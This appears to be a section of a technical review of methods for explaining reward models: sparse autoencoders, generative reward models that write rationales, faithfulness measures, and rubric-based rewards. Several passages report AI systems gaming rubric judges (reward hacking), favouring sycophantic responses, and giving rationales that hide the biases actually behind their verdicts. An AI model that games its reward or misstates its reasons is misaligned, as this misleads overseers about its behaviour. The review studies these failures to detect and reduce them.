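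Two projects cited by He and colleagues apply sparse autoencoders to reward models: *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) and *SAFER* (2025), which concerns safety. Wang and colleagues also tried using sparse autoencoders to find harmful features, but this worked less well than their search.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, apply the same tool to the preference data, before a language model trains on them. They look for features that differ between preferred and rejected responses. If a feature measures something unwanted, they can subtract its score s from the reward:

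$$r' = r - \lambda s$$

Suppose a flattering response has a reward of 5 and a flattery score of 4, while a plain one has a reward of 4 and a flattery score of 0. With λ = 0.5, the flattering response's reward drops to 3, below the plain one's 4. Bhalla and colleagues tested this method by planting traits such as overconfidence in 5% of the training data. Subtracting the feature's score substantially reduced the planted traits, though by varying amounts. This is better evidence than the formula alone because the intervention changed what the language model learned.

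Fein and colleagues make a similar correction inside the reward model. Their method needs little labelled data and reduces simple biases without making the scores worse overall, but it is less effective against other biases.

### What each method would miss

The methods differ most in where their candidate explanations come from, and this largely determines their blind spots.

| Method | Source of candidates | What it would probably miss |
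| --- | --- | --- |
| Contrastive explanations and RATE | Attributes that somebody names | Triple spaces, unless somebody thinks of spacing |
| RewardExplainer | Differences between two responses | A behaviour that both responses share |
| Wang and colleagues' search | Patterns in sampled responses, and variations on them | Flaws that the judge shares |
| ARGO | Patterns across many preferences | Rare biases, which hardly affect agreement |
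| Scoring every token | The whole vocabulary | Anything longer than a token, such as an invented quotation |
| Sparse autoencoders | Features learned from internal activity | A behaviour with no clear feature of its own |

A reward model's bias won't necessarily do harm. Wang and colleagues point out that a language model may never learn some of the biases they found, because it would hardly ever produce the text that earns the extra reward. Triple spaces are probably an example. Invented details are a more urgent problem, since language models already produce them and training can reinforce them from the start.

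## Reward models that write reasons before they score

An ordinary reward model for text returns only a number, so researchers have to infer its reasons. A generative reward model writes reasons itself. It reads a prompt and two responses, writes a rationale comparing them, and ends with a verdict such as "A". If researchers need a number for training, they can use the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the verdict, a method described in *Reward Auditor* (2025). A 90% probability of "A" gives response A a score of −0.11, and a 60% probability gives it −0.51.

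Developers usually train reward models of this kind without regard to the content of the rationale, so the rationale that comes with each score may not explain the reward, though it appears to.

### Training on the verdict alone

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, describe the usual procedure. For each pair of responses, the model makes several attempts, each with a rationale and a verdict. An attempt earns 1 if its verdict matches the human label and 0 if it doesn't. The program then compares each reward with the average of the group and divides by the group's standard deviation σ:

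$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma}$$

Suppose six of eight verdicts are right. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. Every word of an attempt receives the same number, so a rationale full of false claims is reinforced as strongly as a careful one if both end in the right verdict.

A reward model can prefer the right response for the wrong reason. In one example, a reward model compared two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. It called both factually correct and preferred the first for its structure. The human annotator also preferred the first, but because the second contained historical errors. This problem matters less in mathematics, because a faulty derivation rarely arrives at the right answer, while a random guess between two responses is right half the time.

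Wang, Wang and colleagues found flawed rationales in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those from a small model trained specially for the task. They counted a rationale as flawed if its main points didn't match the human critique well enough, so the figures may include some sound reasons that the annotator didn't mention.

### Matching reasons one by one

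Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measure this mismatch more precisely. They took pairs of responses for which experts had written their reasons, had GPT-5 split each explanation into separate, concrete points, and kept the pairs with three to seven points. The model under test lists its own reasons in order of importance before giving a verdict, and another language model matches those reasons to the experts' points.

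In their example, a user wants adverts for something called Tips, with the idea of playing a game in advance to relieve stress and a limit of 100 characters. The expert preferred response B and made four points:

| Expert's point | o3-mini | o3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A leaves out the name "Tips" | Missed | Matched |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit adverts | Missed | Missed |
| A goes over 100 characters | Missed | Matched |
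| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | Missed | Matched |

OpenAI's o3-mini and o3 also chose B. o3-mini praised B's emoji, clear labels and heading, which describes the adverts as under 100 characters. It apparently relied on the heading, while o3 checked the lengths. Their verdicts earn the same mark, but o3-mini matched 0 of 4 reasons and o3 matched 3 of 4.

Each of the model's reasons can match only one of the expert's. Otherwise, a vague reason such as "B follows the instructions better" could get credit for both the missing name and the length limit. Each match gets a score between 0 and 1, which allows for partial matches. For each pair, let S be the highest total score that one-to-one matching allows, and let n be the number of the expert's reasons. Rationale consistency is the average of S/n over all pairs.

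The best of the 19 models scored only about 0.4 for consistency. Models with about equally accurate verdicts could still differ in consistency. For example, o3-mini's score was almost 50% lower than o3's. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so today's best may do better.

A score of 0.4 is better than it sounds, because the test allows each model only five reasons, so it can match at most 5/7, or 71%, of an expert's seven. Two experts wouldn't give exactly the same reasons either, and without knowing how many would match, it is hard to say what a good score is. The measurement seems fairly stable. Two different matching models gave almost identical scores (R² = 0.983), and the ranking of models was similar on creative writing with different annotators (a rank correlation of 0.85).

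Wang, Liu and colleagues use the term "deceptive alignment" for cases where a model reaches the right verdict but gives the wrong reasons. The term usually means that a model behaves well during training in order to pursue other goals later, a much stronger claim than their evidence supports.

### Rewarding the reasons too

They then trained reward models on the reasons as well as the verdict. The reward for reasons, called average precision, is higher when matching reasons come early in the list:

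$$R_{\text{rationale}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k P_k\, I_k$$

Here I_k is 1 if the model's k-th reason matches a human one and 0 if it doesn't, and P_k is the share of the first k reasons that match. If there are four human reasons and the model's first and third reasons match, the reward is (1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42. If its fourth and fifth match instead, the reward is (1/4 + 2/5)/4 = 0.16. The program multiplies this by 1 for a right verdict and by 0 for a wrong one, so the final reward is above zero only if the verdict is right and at least one reason matches.

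The table compares this with training on verdicts alone, using the same procedure and two sizes of the Qwen3 model. Both benchmarks measure how often a model picks the better response.

| Model | Rewarded for | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 billion weights | Verdict | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| 14 billion weights | Reasons × verdict | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| 30 billion weights | Verdict | 84.9% | 75.7% |
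| 30 billion weights | Reasons × verdict | 87.1% | 82.0% |

Rationale consistency rose from 25% before training to 37%, while training on verdicts alone lowered it to 21%. The improvement transferred poorly to creative writing, where consistency rose from 23.9% to 25.3%. Most of the benefit there came from avoiding the drop to 16.8% that verdict-only training caused.

Verdict-only training also raised the share of reasons in which the model praised one response without comparing it with the other, from 18% to 62%. When training rewarded the reasons, that share fell to 0.05%.

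A reward model that judges more accurately should also be better for training. Wang, Liu and colleagues trained a language model with each kind of reward model. On creative writing, it scored 69.1% with the one that writes reasons first and 62.0% with the verdict-only one. On difficult general prompts, it scored 21.2% and 19.1% respectively, with overlapping uncertainty ranges.

One experiment rewarded a model only for the reasons it wrote. Because its verdicts did not affect the reward, the model gave verdicts that contradicted those reasons. A model can evidently learn to write the reasons that people give without basing its verdict on them.

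### Learning from a few human critiques

Most preference data come without written reasons, which are expensive to collect. Wang, Wang and colleagues' method, RM-NLHF, therefore trains a second model to predict how well a rationale would match a human critique, and uses its predictions where no critique exists. They report that rewarding rationales raised a small model's average on seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 64.8%. However, the seven scores they list for the better version average 63.4%, so the gain seems to be 1.9 points, not 3.2.

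Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, keep more of the detail in the critiques. They train on 60,000 pairs, of which 12,000 have human critiques. From these, a helper called MetaCritic learns to write a checklist of key points for any pair, including the other 48,000. It then marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the reward model's rationale. If m, u and e are the numbers of points with each mark, the rationale's score is

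$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

With three points matched, one missing and one incorrect, q is 6/9 = 0.67. If the model had left out the incorrect point, q would be 6/8 = 0.75, so making a false claim lowers q more than omitting it. The reward is 1 + λq for a right verdict, where λ sets how much the rationale counts, and 0 for a wrong one. Unlike the multiplied reward, this reward is still 1 when the verdict is right but the rationale is useless.

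MetaCritic is also used when every attempt at a pair gets the verdict wrong, so that all the rewards are 0 and there is nothing to learn from. The model then revises one attempt using the checklist and the marks, without seeing the right verdict. If the revision gets the verdict right, it replaces the original attempt and earns a reward.

The table gives the average score on seven benchmarks for two models:

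| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 12B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Verdicts only, 60,000 pairs | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Rationale consistency, 12,000 pairs | 65.9% | 66.6% |
| RM-NLHF, 60,000 pairs | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH, 60,000 pairs | 69.2% | 70.3% |

Rationale consistency needs human reasons for every pair, so it could use only 12,000 pairs, a fifth of the data. It still performed nearly as well as verdict-only training on the full dataset. This suggests that a model learns more from a pair with reasons than from one without, but confirming this would require training a verdict-only model on the same 12,000 pairs. RM-NLHF had almost no advantage over verdict-only training in this comparison.

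Li and colleagues also tested the larger model with parts of EnGRICH removed. Without the reward for rationales, the average fell from 70.3% to 68.2%. When only the 12,000 pairs with human critiques had rationale supervision, it fell to 67.4%, the same as training on verdicts alone. It fell to 66.7% when MetaCritic stopped learning to write checklists after its initial training. The human critiques seem to have helped mainly because MetaCritic could extend them to other pairs, for which it needed those pairs' verdict labels.

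### Where the gains come from

Writing reasons can't explain these gains, because the models trained on verdicts alone also write reasons before they decide. Extra computation during judging probably doesn't explain them either. EnGRICH's rationales were about as long as the other methods', and *OSReward* (2026), which tested judges of computer-use agents, found that more thinking raised the weakest judge's score by a few points and the best judge's by almost nothing.

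Training takes more computation. RM-NLHF made each training step 26% slower for a small model and 17% slower for a larger one. But the extra information in the critiques probably matters more. A verdict label gives only a yes-or-no judgment, while the expert's four points about the adverts also show where to look. The small models may also have learned from larger ones, since Li and colleagues used Qwen3.7-Max to turn the human critiques into the checklists that MetaCritic learned from.

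These results are good evidence that human explanations are valuable training data, as they were for Lampinen and colleagues' agents in the odd-one-out tasks. A useful control would reward a model for matching the reasons that experts gave for a different pair, which would remove the relevant information but keep the format and computation the same. Another would use the budget for writing reasons to collect more verdicts instead.

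The improved rationales are also more useful, at least to another language model. Wang, Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro revise answers using only the rationales. On a programming benchmark, the revised answers were correct 87.2% of the time with RM-NLHF's rationales and 82.3% with those from verdict-only training. A critique can help fix an answer even if it did not influence the verdict.

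### Whether the reasons decide the verdict

A judge that always picks the longer response could still match all of an expert's reasons if it has learned what experts tend to say about good responses. Rationale consistency can't detect this because it only compares the judge's reasons with the expert's. A causal test has to change something and check whether the verdict changes, as the add and remove tests do for ordinary reward models.

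Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested judges on 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of creative texts. They labelled one response in each pair as written in 1950 and the other as written in 2025, then swapped the labels, which should make no difference to the judge's choice. For each judge, the table shows how much more often it picked a response labelled 2025, and how often the dates appeared in its reasons.

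| Judge | Factual: shift | Factual: mentioned | Creative: shift | Creative: mentioned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 30 points | 0% | 16 points | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 points | 0% | 9 points | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 points | 46% | 31 points | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 points | 57% | 29 points | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 points | 0% | 14 points | 0% |

The largest shift was 71 points, for Claude 3 Haiku on creative writing, and its reasons never mentioned the dates. Someone who read only the reasons would miss nearly all of this bias. However, the output format had the models write each choice before its reason, so the reasons could not affect the choices. The study is therefore weaker evidence about reward models that write their reasons first.

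*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) compares different orders of verdict and explanation. In most of its experiments, a language model wrote two paraphrases of the same summary, so neither was really better. Five small judge models compared the paraphrases without labels, with labels attributing one to a language model and the other to older software, or with those labels swapped. In another condition, the judges gave a verdict with the labels swapped and then saw the original labels. Judges that gave a verdict followed by a brief explanation changed their verdict in 76% to 85% of these cases, although the texts were the same.

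The explanations changed even when the verdicts stayed the same. Tapwal and colleagues put the average change at 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. This average is hard to believe because, by their formula, the two explanations would need a cosine similarity of −0.5 or lower, which is very unusual for two texts on the same subject. The figure may instead be the share of explanations that changed noticeably. The new wording favoured the label about 43% of the time for one judge, 25% to 35% for another and at most 10% for the other three.

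One remedy, Proof-Before-Preference, has the judge first write notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, with quotations from the texts. The judge can't change these notes afterward and must score the summaries from them alone. Judges using this method changed their verdict in only 5% to 22% of cases after seeing the original labels. They also declared far more ties, but this probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, because judges that received the four criteria without having to commit to notes also declared ties for most pairs and still changed their verdict in 76% to 82% of cases.

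Criteria alone could even increase judges' bias towards longer summaries. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, judges with criteria moved 9 to 14 percentage points towards it, compared with 4 to 11 for plain judges and at most 2 for judges with fixed notes. The study reports no uncertainty ranges. Tapwal and colleagues stress that ignoring irrelevant labels is necessary but not sufficient for a trustworthy explanation. A judge could ignore every label and still favour longer summaries without including length in its stated reasons.

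Writing the reasons first doesn't guarantee that they affect the answer, because the model may have settled on one before it starts to write. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that a simple probe, a small program that reads a network's internal activity, could often predict a language model's answer before its reasoning began. Pushing the activity in the direction the probe had found changed the answer. The model then sometimes invented false facts to support the new answer, or stated true facts that didn't imply it.

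On harder problems, the reasoning seems to help produce the answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) used puzzles with several possible answers, and a probe applied before the reasoning did no better than chance. One model was right 17.8% of the time (about chance) when it answered directly and 51.1% of the time when it reasoned first.

The best evidence that reasoning can affect a reward model's verdict comes from *Judging in Latent Space* (2026), whose reward model reasons in compressed internal codes that people can't read. The paper took reasoning produced under one criterion and inserted it into a judgement whose instructions gave a different one. This moved the preference by 2.75 in log-odds on average, enough to turn an even choice into a 94% preference. Changing both the reasoning and the criterion in the instructions moved it by 4.58, so the reasoning carried much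 of the criterion's influence.

Even a reason that correctly describes something inside the network may have no influence on the verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, tested 50 judges on pairs in which the better-looking response is actually worse. The verdicts agreed with people only 45.6% of the time. A probe trained on the same judges' internal activity reached 84.6%, or 68.6% after the researchers removed the effect of length and other surface features. The internal activity therefore contained useful information that the verdicts didn't reflect, so a rationale might mention a flaw that doesn't affect the verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram also changed verdicts by editing the internal activity, but they note that this doesn't prove a judge normally uses the information the probe found.

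### Measures of faithfulness that disagree

Researchers want to replace these separate experiments with a single score for faithfulness, but the available scores often conflict. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that three common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. The proof covers explanations that select or weight parts of the input, but written reasons raise the same difficulty.

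Suppose a judge is 95% confident that the second advert is better. One explanation cites the missing name and another cites the hashtags.

| Explanation | Confidence with only this evidence | Confidence without this evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing name | 80% | 93% |
| Hashtags | 60% | 85% |

Sufficiency measures whether the cited evidence is enough by itself. The missing name scores higher on this measure, because it alone keeps confidence at 80%. Comprehensiveness measures how much confidence falls when the evidence is removed. The hashtags score higher here, because removing them lowers confidence by 10 points, while removing the missing name lowers it by only 2. The length limit can largely make up for the missing name, so the name looks unimportant as long as the limit is there.

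The same effect makes a result from medicine harder to interpret. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) removed the clinical concepts that six language models had cited when answering exam questions, and found that only 23.3% were necessary for the answer. Some of the others were probably irrelevant, but some may have been good evidence that was unnecessary because other symptoms supported the same answer.

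Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure should depend on what the explanation is for. An engineer who wants to remove a bias from a reward model needs to know what happens without the cited feature. Sufficiency is more useful for checking whether the stated reasons justify a verdict.

Measures of faithfulness can disagree widely in practice. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two of them to written explanations of answers to common-sense questions. The measures disagreed in 48% of cases, close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) compared two models, one already known to be more faithful, and one of its measures ranked the less faithful model higher. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) recommends considering such measures together, because each captures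 a different aspect of faithfulness.

Training on a faithfulness measure can also make explanations worse. Some measures delete part of a model's reasoning and check whether the answer changes. When *CRoS* (2026) used two such measures as rewards, the models wrote shorter and less informative reasoning. Only 27% and 30% of the reasoning explicitly derived the final answer under the two measures, compared with 74% under a method that doesn't delete anything. A reward model trained on such a measure could get a better faithfulness score by giving less informative reasons.

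## Rewards assembled from written criteria

A reward model can write good reasons that have no effect on its verdict. A rubric makes each reason count by giving it a number. Somebody writes a list of criteria, a language model acting as judge scores a response on each one, and a weighted sum of the scores is the reward:

$$R = \sum_k w_k\, s_k$$

Here s_k is the score on criterion k and w_k is its weight, which is negative for bad behaviour.

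Suppose a user shares a poem, says they love it, and asks for feedback. Response A is mostly praise, and response B suggests improvements. The judge scores each response from 0 to 4 on three criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Makes specific suggestions | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Is kind | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Bends to the user's opinion | −0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Reward | | 7.5 | 7 |

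Response A earns 1 + 8 − 1.5 = 7.5 and response B earns 3 + 4 = 7, so A wins because it is kinder. If the developer changes the last weight from −0.5 to −1, A drops to 6 and B wins with 7. The two responses tie at a weight of −2/3. With an ordinary reward model, the developer would have to collect new comparisons and hope that training on them produced the intended change.

### Earlier versions

Developers have built rewards from named scores for several years. ArmoRM, a reward model from 2024, predicts scores for several attributes of a response and combines them with weights that depend on the prompt. OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards, also from 2024, used a language model to check responses against written safety rules. In *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, a prompted language model scores several features and logistic regression finds their weights. *QA-LIGN* (Dineen, RRV and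 colleagues, 2025) splits a single reward into separate evaluations for principles such as honesty and harmlessness.

The simplest version does not weight the criteria. In *AutoRubric*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train a model to solve problems that include images. A language model writes a list of checkpoints for each problem by comparing the trained model's correct solutions and keeping the steps they share. The reward combines the share of checkpoints met with a mark for the final answer. If each counts for half, a right answer that meets three of four checkpoints earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875, while a right answer with nonsensical reasoning that meets none earns 0.5.

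### Turning a constitution into 329 criteria

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) built a much larger rubric from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, a long document about how the company wants its AI to behave. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn the text into 329 criteria, each with a definition, a scoring scale, a quotation from the constitution and notes for the judge. About 60% of the criteria come from the sections on avoiding harm and being helpful.

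The researchers wanted each criterion to measure one behaviour, with a higher score always meaning more of it. They replaced an early draft's single criterion for political balance with two, one for how fully a response develops left-leaning arguments and one for how fully it develops right-leaning arguments. The two scores together distinguish a response that argues both sides from one that argues neither. They also dropped behaviours that nobody can judge from a single response, such as deliberate underperformance.

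Sycophancy is also hard to judge from one response, because praise may be deserved. The judge therefore runs a counterfactual test, in which it removes the user's opinion from the prompt, gets a fresh response from the same model, and scores how much closer the original is to what the user wanted to hear. The rubric uses a similar test for discrimination, removing demographic details instead.

Many of the 329 criteria almost never applied to the prompts in the experiments, so the researchers used 89 that varied enough to be informative or that they planned to adjust. To find starting weights, they showed a language model the constitution and several responses, and asked for the best one. They removed that response and asked again until they had a full ranking. They then chose the weights that made these rankings most probable under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry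 formula to more than two options. The probability that a response comes first is

$$P(i \text{ first}) = \frac{e^{R_i}}{\sum_j e^{R_j}}$$

and the same formula applies to the remaining responses at each later step. If three responses have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the first comes top with a probability of 67%, and the second then beats the third with a probability of 73%, so the whole ranking has a probability of 49%.

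Gaebler and colleagues did this separately for Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, with about 800 rankings for each. Each model they planned to train also scored the criteria and ranked the responses, so its blind spots could affect both the scores and the weights.

### Adjusting the weights

To test whether changing the weights changes behaviour, Gaebler and colleagues prepared a pool of varied responses to each training prompt. They used the adjusted reward to pick the best response from each pool and trained the model to imitate the chosen responses. They then tested the model on new prompts, for which it had to write its own answers.

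The first experiment used 2,000 questions on 25 political topics, with seven topics reserved for testing. The researchers raised the weight on conservative arguments and lowered the weight on liberal ones by the same amount. GPT-5.6 Luna judged each answer's political lean on a scale from −3 (liberal) to +3 (conservative). All three models moved in the intended direction, including on the reserved topics. Gemma and Qwen reached or passed both ends of the range the researchers found among existing models.

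In the second experiment, the researchers raised the weights on four helpfulness criteria and left the others unchanged. They used requests for which the more helpful of two existing responses was also the less safe one. The trained models became more helpful and more harmful, including on kinds of harmful request that were absent from the training data. This result is expected for such requests, and it shows that a developer can use the weights to choose a balance between helpfulness and safety but not to remove the trade-off.

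The political and helpfulness adjustments were largely independent. Changing the political weights had little effect on harmfulness, but raising the helpfulness weights made some of the most conservative models more liberal, especially Gemma. Scores on a general knowledge test stayed broadly stable. On an instruction-following test, Qwen and GPT-OSS generally scored below their untrained versions, while Gemma generally scored above its own. Each setting had only one training run.

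These experiments provide little evidence about prolonged reinforcement learning. The reward was used only to pick from a fixed pool, often of two to five responses, so the model could not search for text that the judge would wrongly score highly. Gaebler and colleagues leave open how well their reward would work if the model could do so.

### Finding and blocking unwanted incentives

The sycophancy experiment shows how reading a reward's weights can reveal a problem before training begins. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but sycophancy got a positive weight when the weights were fitted to Gemma's rankings. Its weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS.

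Gaebler and colleagues then added penalties for sycophancy and for the opposite fault, disagreeing just to seem independent. In the test, a user shared a piece of writing and said they either liked or disliked it, and the model rated it from 1 to 5. Stronger penalties substantially reduced the gap between the two ratings in all three models. Training used poems and mathematical solutions, but the gap also shrank for written arguments. The gap didn't disappear, partly because errors in the sycophancy scores sometimes gave the more sycophantic response the higher reward.

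A developer can also prevent such weights by requiring weights to be at least zero for good behaviours and at most zero for bad ones. The rankings then determine only how much each criterion matters. Rewards fitted this way gave similar results.

The last experiment tested whether a rubric can resist biased training data. A model had to recommend one of two jobs to a person. One was in an occupation where at least 90% of workers are women, and the other was in an occupation where at most 10% are. The researchers changed some of the preference labels to favour the stereotypical job, raising the share of stereotypical preferences in steps from an initial 52–58% to 100%.

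Models trained with ordinary neural reward models recommended stereotypical jobs more often as the bias in the labels grew. Their film recommendations also became more stereotypical, although they were not trained on that task. With rubric rewards, both kinds of recommendation changed little. The rubric records whether a response treats people differently because of their gender, but not which gender benefits, so no weight on that criterion can favour the stereotype. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, make the same argument for decisions such as hiring and university admissions, where past judgements may be biased.

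The comparison probably exaggerates the rubric's advantage. The neural reward models were trained on 400 job preferences, all subject to the added bias, while the rubric's weights came from 200 of those preferences plus about 600 unaltered rankings from the other experiments. A fairer test would give both kinds of reward model the same data. A rubric that protects against a bad preference by being unable to express it may also be unable to express a good one that its designers forgot.

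### What the weights don't explain

The weighted sum is exact, but a neural network produces each score in it. If a response gets 3 out of 4 for honesty, the rubric shows how much the 3 contributed to the reward, but not why the judge gave a 3 rather than a 2. The judge may write a reason, but that reason has the same problems as other model-written explanations.

Weights can also misrepresent how much each criterion matters. Many judges score a criterion by how much more probable "yes" is than "no", and that gap tends to be wider for some criteria than others. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, define a criterion's gain as the difference between its average score when responses meet it and when they don't. The criterion's real influence is its weight times its gain. Suppose three criteria each have a weight of 1 but have gains of 30, 10 and 10,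 and unmet criteria score 0. A response that meets only the first scores 30, while one that meets the other two scores 20.

In their data, the gain averaged 22 with a standard deviation of about 9. Rescaling the scores to give every criterion the same gain made rankings worse, partly because stretching a criterion with a small gain also magnifies its noise. The share of groups of responses that the reward ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. Limiting how much any one criterion could separate two responses worked better.

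Weights are harder to interpret when criteria overlap. Suppose "clear" and "well organised" always get the same score s. Weights of 1 and 1 give a reward of 2s, and so do weights of 3 and −1, even though the second pair appears to penalise good organisation. Some overlap is likely among 89 criteria. Gemma's positive weight on sycophancy might partly reflect overlap with something harmless, such as warmth, so a surprising weight is a reason to test the reward but doesn't prove a flaw.

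It is also unclear how closely a rubric reward should agree with other reward models. On requests where being helpful could cause harm, the rankings from Gaebler and colleagues' rewards for Gemma and Qwen agreed with those of five neural reward models about as closely as the five agreed with each other. For GPT-OSS the correlations were only 0.35 to 0.45, and agreement was lower in the other experiments. Low agreement could mean that the rubric misses something important, or that it avoids a bias that the neural models share.

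### How models exploit rubrics

Prolonged reinforcement learning puts much more pressure on a rubric than choosing from a fixed pool does. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. The judge was either the weak GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models, not used in training, checked the scores.

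Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger judge kept improving.

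The researchers sorted 53,447 of these false credits into three kinds of error. In 36% of cases, the criterion required several things and the judge gave credit though the response met only some of them. In 35%, the judge credited something the response only implied or left out. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a loose match, such as a mention of the right topic. Both judges made these errors in nearly the same proportions, although the weak one made about seven times as many.

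A stronger judge solved only part of the problem. When the panel compared medical answers using the rubric, it preferred the model trained with the stronger judge on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but reduced factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

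The rubric's weighting helps explain this. About 90% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% depended on checking that claims were true or that something unwanted was absent. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this evidence is correlational, and they had only one training run per setting. Still, anyone could have calculated the 90% figure from the rubric before training, which would be impossible with a reward model that produces only a score.

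Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) provide causal evidence in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by planting biases in a judge. They added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a response had a certain feature, such as particular words or praise for itself. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. It did so sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8, a model trained without a planted bias scored 47.4, and one trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1.

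### Changing how the criteria combine

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* attributes the damage that remains with a good judge to missing criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that the problem is adding up points across criteria, which lets a response make up for missing a vital criterion by meeting several easy ones. After training on medical rubrics, a small model's score on the usual HealthBench criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by doctors fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In response to "My baby has a fever", it wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case, one of which requires a referral that isn't buried in text.

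The flaw was measurable before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and rescored them. Naming a concrete item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A harmless paraphrase changed it by about 1 point.

Their solution groups related criteria and awards a group's points only if the response meets every criterion in it. Suppose a group for the feverish baby asks for the baby's age, the warning signs, and when to call an ambulance. A response that covers only the first two earns two thirds of the points when the criteria are summed and none when they are grouped. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss on the doctors' criteria, while making answers 42% shorter recovered almost none.

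The full method also gives each group a condition that cancels its points, such as delaying urgent care. It raised the score on the doctors' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. Adding up the points is therefore part of the problem, but most of the loss has some other cause, plausibly missing criteria. The cancelling conditions are also a way of adding what the rubric left out. Grouping makes the reward a less detailed explanation, because the judge gives one verdict per group and a reader can't tell which criterion failed.

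The damage varies by subject. Rubric training seems to have worked well for writing, since two judges who compared pieces without a rubric almost never preferred the untrained model's work.

### Other repairs

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the rubric unchanged but ignores a random part of it at each training step, so the model can't rely on the same easy points. Without dropout, the weak judge's score on difficult medical questions kept rising to 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and then fell. Dropping about half of the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Dropout reduced the decline in science but did not prevent it, as the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout.

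Overlap between criteria weakens this method too. If three criteria measure nearly the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which improved the results further.

Several other methods try to fix the rubric or the judge. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training. *MetaRubric* (2026) targets judges that give credit for content that isn't in the response. It uses responses to revise the criteria and adjusts the weights of groups of criteria to the model's errors. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) checks criteria with ordinary programs where possible and shows the judge only the information it needs. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) tracks the dimensions of a rubric separately to detect exploitation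 that a rising total score can hide.

Adding a penalty for each fault as it appears may not be enough. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes a length penalty that shortened answers as intended, but also made the model overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. A developer who changes one weight therefore needs to check behaviour that the weight doesn't target, as Gaebler and colleagues did for politics and harm.

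An earlier approach uses criteria to improve an ordinary reward model instead of replacing it. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a language model lists the attributes that should determine a response's quality, such as factual accuracy, then rewrites responses to make them better or worse on one attribute at a time. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. The rewrites may also change length or style, so to discourage the reward model from relying on those, the researchers pair the same responses with an unrelated question and label them a tie, since neither answers it.

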